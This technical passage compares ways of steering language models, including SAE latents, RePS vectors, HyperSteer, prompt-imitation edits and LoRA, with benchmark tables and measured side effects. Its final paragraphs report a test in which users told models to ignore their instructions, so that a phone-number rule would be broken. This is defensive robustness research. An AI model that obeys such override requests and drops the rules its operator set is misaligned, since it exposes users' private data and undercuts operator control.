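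Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels instead. They used the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, such as "baseball", and counted a latent as predicting a tag if it was active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. To match latents with tags, they used a modified F1 score:

2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses. For a tag that appears on 1% of posts, their settings make w about 10, so a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. This favours latents that respond to posts mainly about the topic. They removed tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with low output scores, then kept the 50 best remaining latent-tag pairs.

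On several Stack Exchange forums, steering with these latents scored about 0.6, similar to what LoRA had scored in AXBENCH. Prompting still did better. Some SAE latents therefore steer well, but the selection keeps only concepts that have a good latent. The SAE may not have one for the particular concept someone needs.

The comparison with LoRA is also uneven. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AXBENCH, which measured it on different concepts. They reran prompting, and it scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on Neuronpedia's descriptions, possibly because the tags are simpler. LoRA might also have scored higher on the tags for the same reason.

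Wu and colleagues say they selected the steering strength for each method "independently for every concept", and they plot how the selected strengths vary. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore appear to be mistaken when they say that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all latents, and when they present tuning it for each latent as a change. Tuning each concept separately can't explain the improvement. The choice of latents and the simpler labels are more likely causes, and Jørgensen and Hansen's more thorough search for the best strength may also have helped. The output score contributed only modestly.

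### Better ways to train a vector

Changes in training have improved steering vectors more than better selection has improved SAE latents. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained vectors on pairs of replies to the same request, one with the concept (yᶜ) and one without (y). Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), trains the steered model to prefer yᶜ by increasing

Δ = (β/|yᶜ|) log P(yᶜ) − (1/|y|) log P(y)

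P is the probability that the steered model gives to a reply, and |y| is the number of tokens in y. The weight β is at least 1 and is larger when the unsteered model gives yᶜ a low probability. The training loss is −log σ(Δ), where σ is the sigmoid function, plus a similar term for suppression. For that term, the method removes the activations' component along the vector, and training favors y over yᶜ.

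On Gemma 3 27B, with 100 concepts, a single RePS vector scored 1.269, LoRA trained in the same way scored 0.982, and prompting scored 1.547. The vector has far fewer trainable parameters than LoRA, so LoRA's lower score wasn't due to a lack of capacity. Wu, Yu and colleagues say that a longer search for good settings might have improved LoRA's score.

*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate network to generate steering vectors from a description of the concept and the steered model's activations. After training on thousands of descriptions, the network also worked on new ones, so adding a concept takes a sentence of text instead of a new set of examples.

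A prompt also works by changing activations, and Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained a steering method to copy those changes. They ran a model on the same reply with and without a steering instruction and compared the activations. The instruction changed some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas an ordinary steering vector changes every token by the same amount. They therefore used the edit

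h ← h + α·ReLU(w·h + b)·d

where d is the steering direction. The ReLU term is a linear probe with negative scores set to zero, and it determines how strongly to steer each token. This gives reading and steering separate vectors, w and d, so neither has to do both jobs. In the best version, Heyman and Vandeputte trained an edit of this kind at every layer.

The table compares these methods on AXBENCH's concepts for layer 20 of both models:

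| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| LoRA, original benchmark | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| LoRA, trained with RePS | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| One vector, trained with RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Imitation of a prompt, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

The leads over prompting on the 9B model are small enough that they could disappear in a rerun. On the 2B model, the imitation method had a larger lead, but relevance dropped noticeably.

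Prompting kept a clear advantage for some precise instructions about format. Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of such instructions when they were in the prompt, compared with 71.9% with the best steering method. Some of these instructions include a number, such as a required number of sections, which one fixed direction can't represent. Combining the prompt with a single-layer version of the steering edit raised the figure to 93.1%, with almost no loss of coherence.

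### Damage to other abilities

Bao and colleagues used short versions of two standard tests to check whether a steered model can still do arithmetic and answer factual questions, which AXBENCH doesn't measure. They compared ordinary vectors, which edit every token, with vectors that edit only a few tokens of the prompt (the first two and the last two on Qwen2.5-32B). The vectors in the table were trained on preferences between replies, and the accuracies are averages over 50 concepts.

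| Qwen2.5-32B | AXBENCH score | Knowledge questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 74.0% | 97.0% |
| Prompting | 1.060 | 63.8% | 93.4% |
| Vector on every token | 0.982 | 39.2% | 6.9% |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 1.102 | 59.2% | 79.2% |

Applying the vector to every token scored reasonably well on AXBENCH, but the model lost almost all of its ability to do arithmetic. Editing only four tokens avoided most of this damage, though it still reduced accuracy far more than prompting did. On the two Gemma models, vectors of this kind also steered less well on long prompts.

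*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, including prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning. It measured 15 properties, among them mathematics, factual knowledge, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. No method that edits activations made the model express the concept more strongly than prompting did without causing more side effects overall. This was also true of Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method, which had beaten prompting on AXBENCH. When requests were in other languages, steering often still produced the concept, but relevance and fluency fell further.

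The overall ranking depends on how one weighs the side effects against one another, and minimum quality standards can also change it. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) required minimum ratings for fluency and relevance on AXBENCH. A minimum of 1.0 made little difference, but minimums above 1.2 hurt the methods with the strongest steering effects most. At 1.7, none of the 50 concepts met the standard with every method.

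AXBENCH itself is in English. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests steering across languages, 32 in all according to Yang and colleagues.

### How different are steering and LoRA?

LoRA and steering vectors look like different kinds of change, but LoRA may work largely by adding a constant vector. If z is the input to a weight matrix, LoRA adds BAz to the matrix's output. With μ as the average input, this splits into two parts:

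BAz = BAμ + BA(z − μ)

The first part is the same for every input, like a steering vector, while the second depends on the input. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, measured both parts in LoRA adapters for 18 language models. On 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, the constant part alone kept 85% of the improvement from LoRA.

Either the constant part or the rest can produce most of the improvement by itself. When Gröger and colleagues removed the constant part, 61% of the improvement remained, and two other ways of removing it left 75% and 84%. The 85% figure is therefore not the constant part's share of the improvement.

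They then trained one constant vector per layer directly. These vectors reached an average accuracy of 0.746 on the 17 tasks, compared with 0.745 for LoRA and 0.620 for the original models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, they have about 43,000 trainable parameters, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA. Training still requires gradients through the whole model, so the saving is mostly in storage.

These vectors are much more capable than the usual steering vector because they are trained by gradient descent and applied at every layer. The result is weak evidence of what a difference-in-means vector at one layer can do, but it suggests that LoRA's advantage over simple steering in AXBENCH comes more from training on the output than from changing weights.

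When Gröger and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on rules the model could not already know (a letter cipher and an arbitrary lookup table), the constant part of LoRA kept only 74% of the improvement. Constant vectors trained directly on these tasks still performed as well as LoRA.

### Lasting and removable changes

Fine-tuning suits a change that should apply to every request. After a LoRA adapter is merged into the weights, the model runs on ordinary software and every copy of the weights includes the change. A steering vector works only if whoever runs the model adds it to the activations each time. A company whose customers run the model themselves can't rely on a vector to protect personal data, because the customers can leave it out.

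Heyman and Vandeputte cite evidence that fine-tuning a model for a new task can accidentally weaken its existing safeguards. If the company has kept only the merged model, it can't switch the change off.

A steering vector is the better choice when a change is temporary, differs between users or needs adjustable strength. For example, a company could suppress phone numbers in public chats but not in an internal directory. A separate LoRA adapter can do this too, but Wu, Yu and colleagues point out that swapping adapters adds computation while the model writes.

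Prompting is usually the first thing to try, since it needs no training or access to activations. Its main weakness is that users can tell the model to ignore the prompt. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this by using prompts or steering vectors to keep a model from following 20 rules, such as including a telephone number in the reply. Users then told the model to ignore its instructions. On a scale from 0 to 2, where higher means better suppression without loss of quality, an instruction at the start of the prompt scored 0.275 on Gemma 3 27B, and a RePS vector scored 0.734. The instruction did worse on larger models, which are better at following instructions, including a user's request to ignore the prompt.

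Without such attacks, prompting suppressed AXBENCH's concepts better on the same model, with a score of 1.258 against 1.031. A company worried about phone numbers could use both, but a score of 0.734 out of 2 is too low to rely on, so the company would still need a detector to check the replies.
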